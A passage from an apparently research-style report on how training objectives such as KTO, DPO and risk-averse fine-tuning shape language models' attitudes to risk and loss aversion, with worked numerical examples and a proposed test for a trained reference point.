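Ethayarajh and colleagues show that DPO and a version of the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO belong to the same family as KTO, so they too contain a reference point in this sense. Such objectives are common in post-training, yet the post-trained models that followed expected value most closely in Marks and Vollberg's experiment showed little or no loss aversion. A reference point in the training objective may therefore not be enough to make a model loss averse.

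The paper also proves that data on which answer people prefer can't show where they draw the line between good and bad, a result much like the earlier ones on what choices can identify. Suppose one person would score two answers at 3 and 1, and another would score them at −1 and −3. The difference is 2 for both, so the standard model of preferences gives each person an 88 per cent chance of preferring the better answer. But if both measure from zero and β is 1, KTO's formula values the answers at 0.95 and 0.73 for the first person and at 0.27 and 0.05 for the second.

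### Training a model towards a chosen attitude

Other training methods deliberately build an attitude to risk into the objective. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback maximises the average reward. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that instead optimises a risk measure, so training increasingly concentrates on the prompts with the worst results. The method was tested on GPT-2 and GPT-J, two small older models, with the aim of preventing toxic text.

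Suppose one way of answering always earns a reward of 5, while another earns 6 in 99 cases out of 100 and −20 in the remaining case. The second has the higher average, 5.74, but its worst 5 per cent of results average only 0.8, so a method that maximises that figure selects the first. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model whose degree of risk aversion users can adjust without retraining it.

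Both methods address rare harmful outputs. A model could reliably avoid toxic text and still run a promotion at a loss to reach last month's revenue. The average of the worst results is also a coherent risk measure, so it has no reference point.

Wang, Li and Chen fine-tuned models to make the same choices between lotteries as simulated agents with known utility functions. One agent followed prospect theory with α = 0.88, λ = 2.25 and r = $500. Showing a model up to 40 of an agent's choices in the prompt didn't help it predict the rest, but fine-tuning did. After DPO, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct matched the prospect-theory agent in 93 per cent of new choices. The agent's choices were noisy, so even its true formula predicted only 95 per cent of them.

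The trained attitude didn't carry over fully to other settings. When there were four lotteries to choose from instead of two, the same model matched the agent's choices 73 per cent of the time, while the true formula matched them 84 per cent of the time. Wang, Li and Chen also gave a questionnaire to models they had trained on simpler utility functions. The training mainly changed answers about financial risks and had less effect on answers about health, ethics, recreation and social life.

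The model could have scored 93 per cent without learning a reference point of $500 if most of the lotteries had outcomes on only one side of $500, or if one option was much better. A direct test would offer the model a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with equal chances of ending $100 below that amount or $120 above it. An agent with the trained parameters refuses this gamble when the sure amount is $500 but accepts it when the sure amount is $100 or $900.

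That test would also help check the methods in this report. Nobody knows most models' true reference points, so nobody can tell whether an estimate is right. Here the researchers chose the target, and the test questions wouldn't have to mention it. If the model passed the test at $500, a second team that didn't know the figure could try to recover it from the model's choices.
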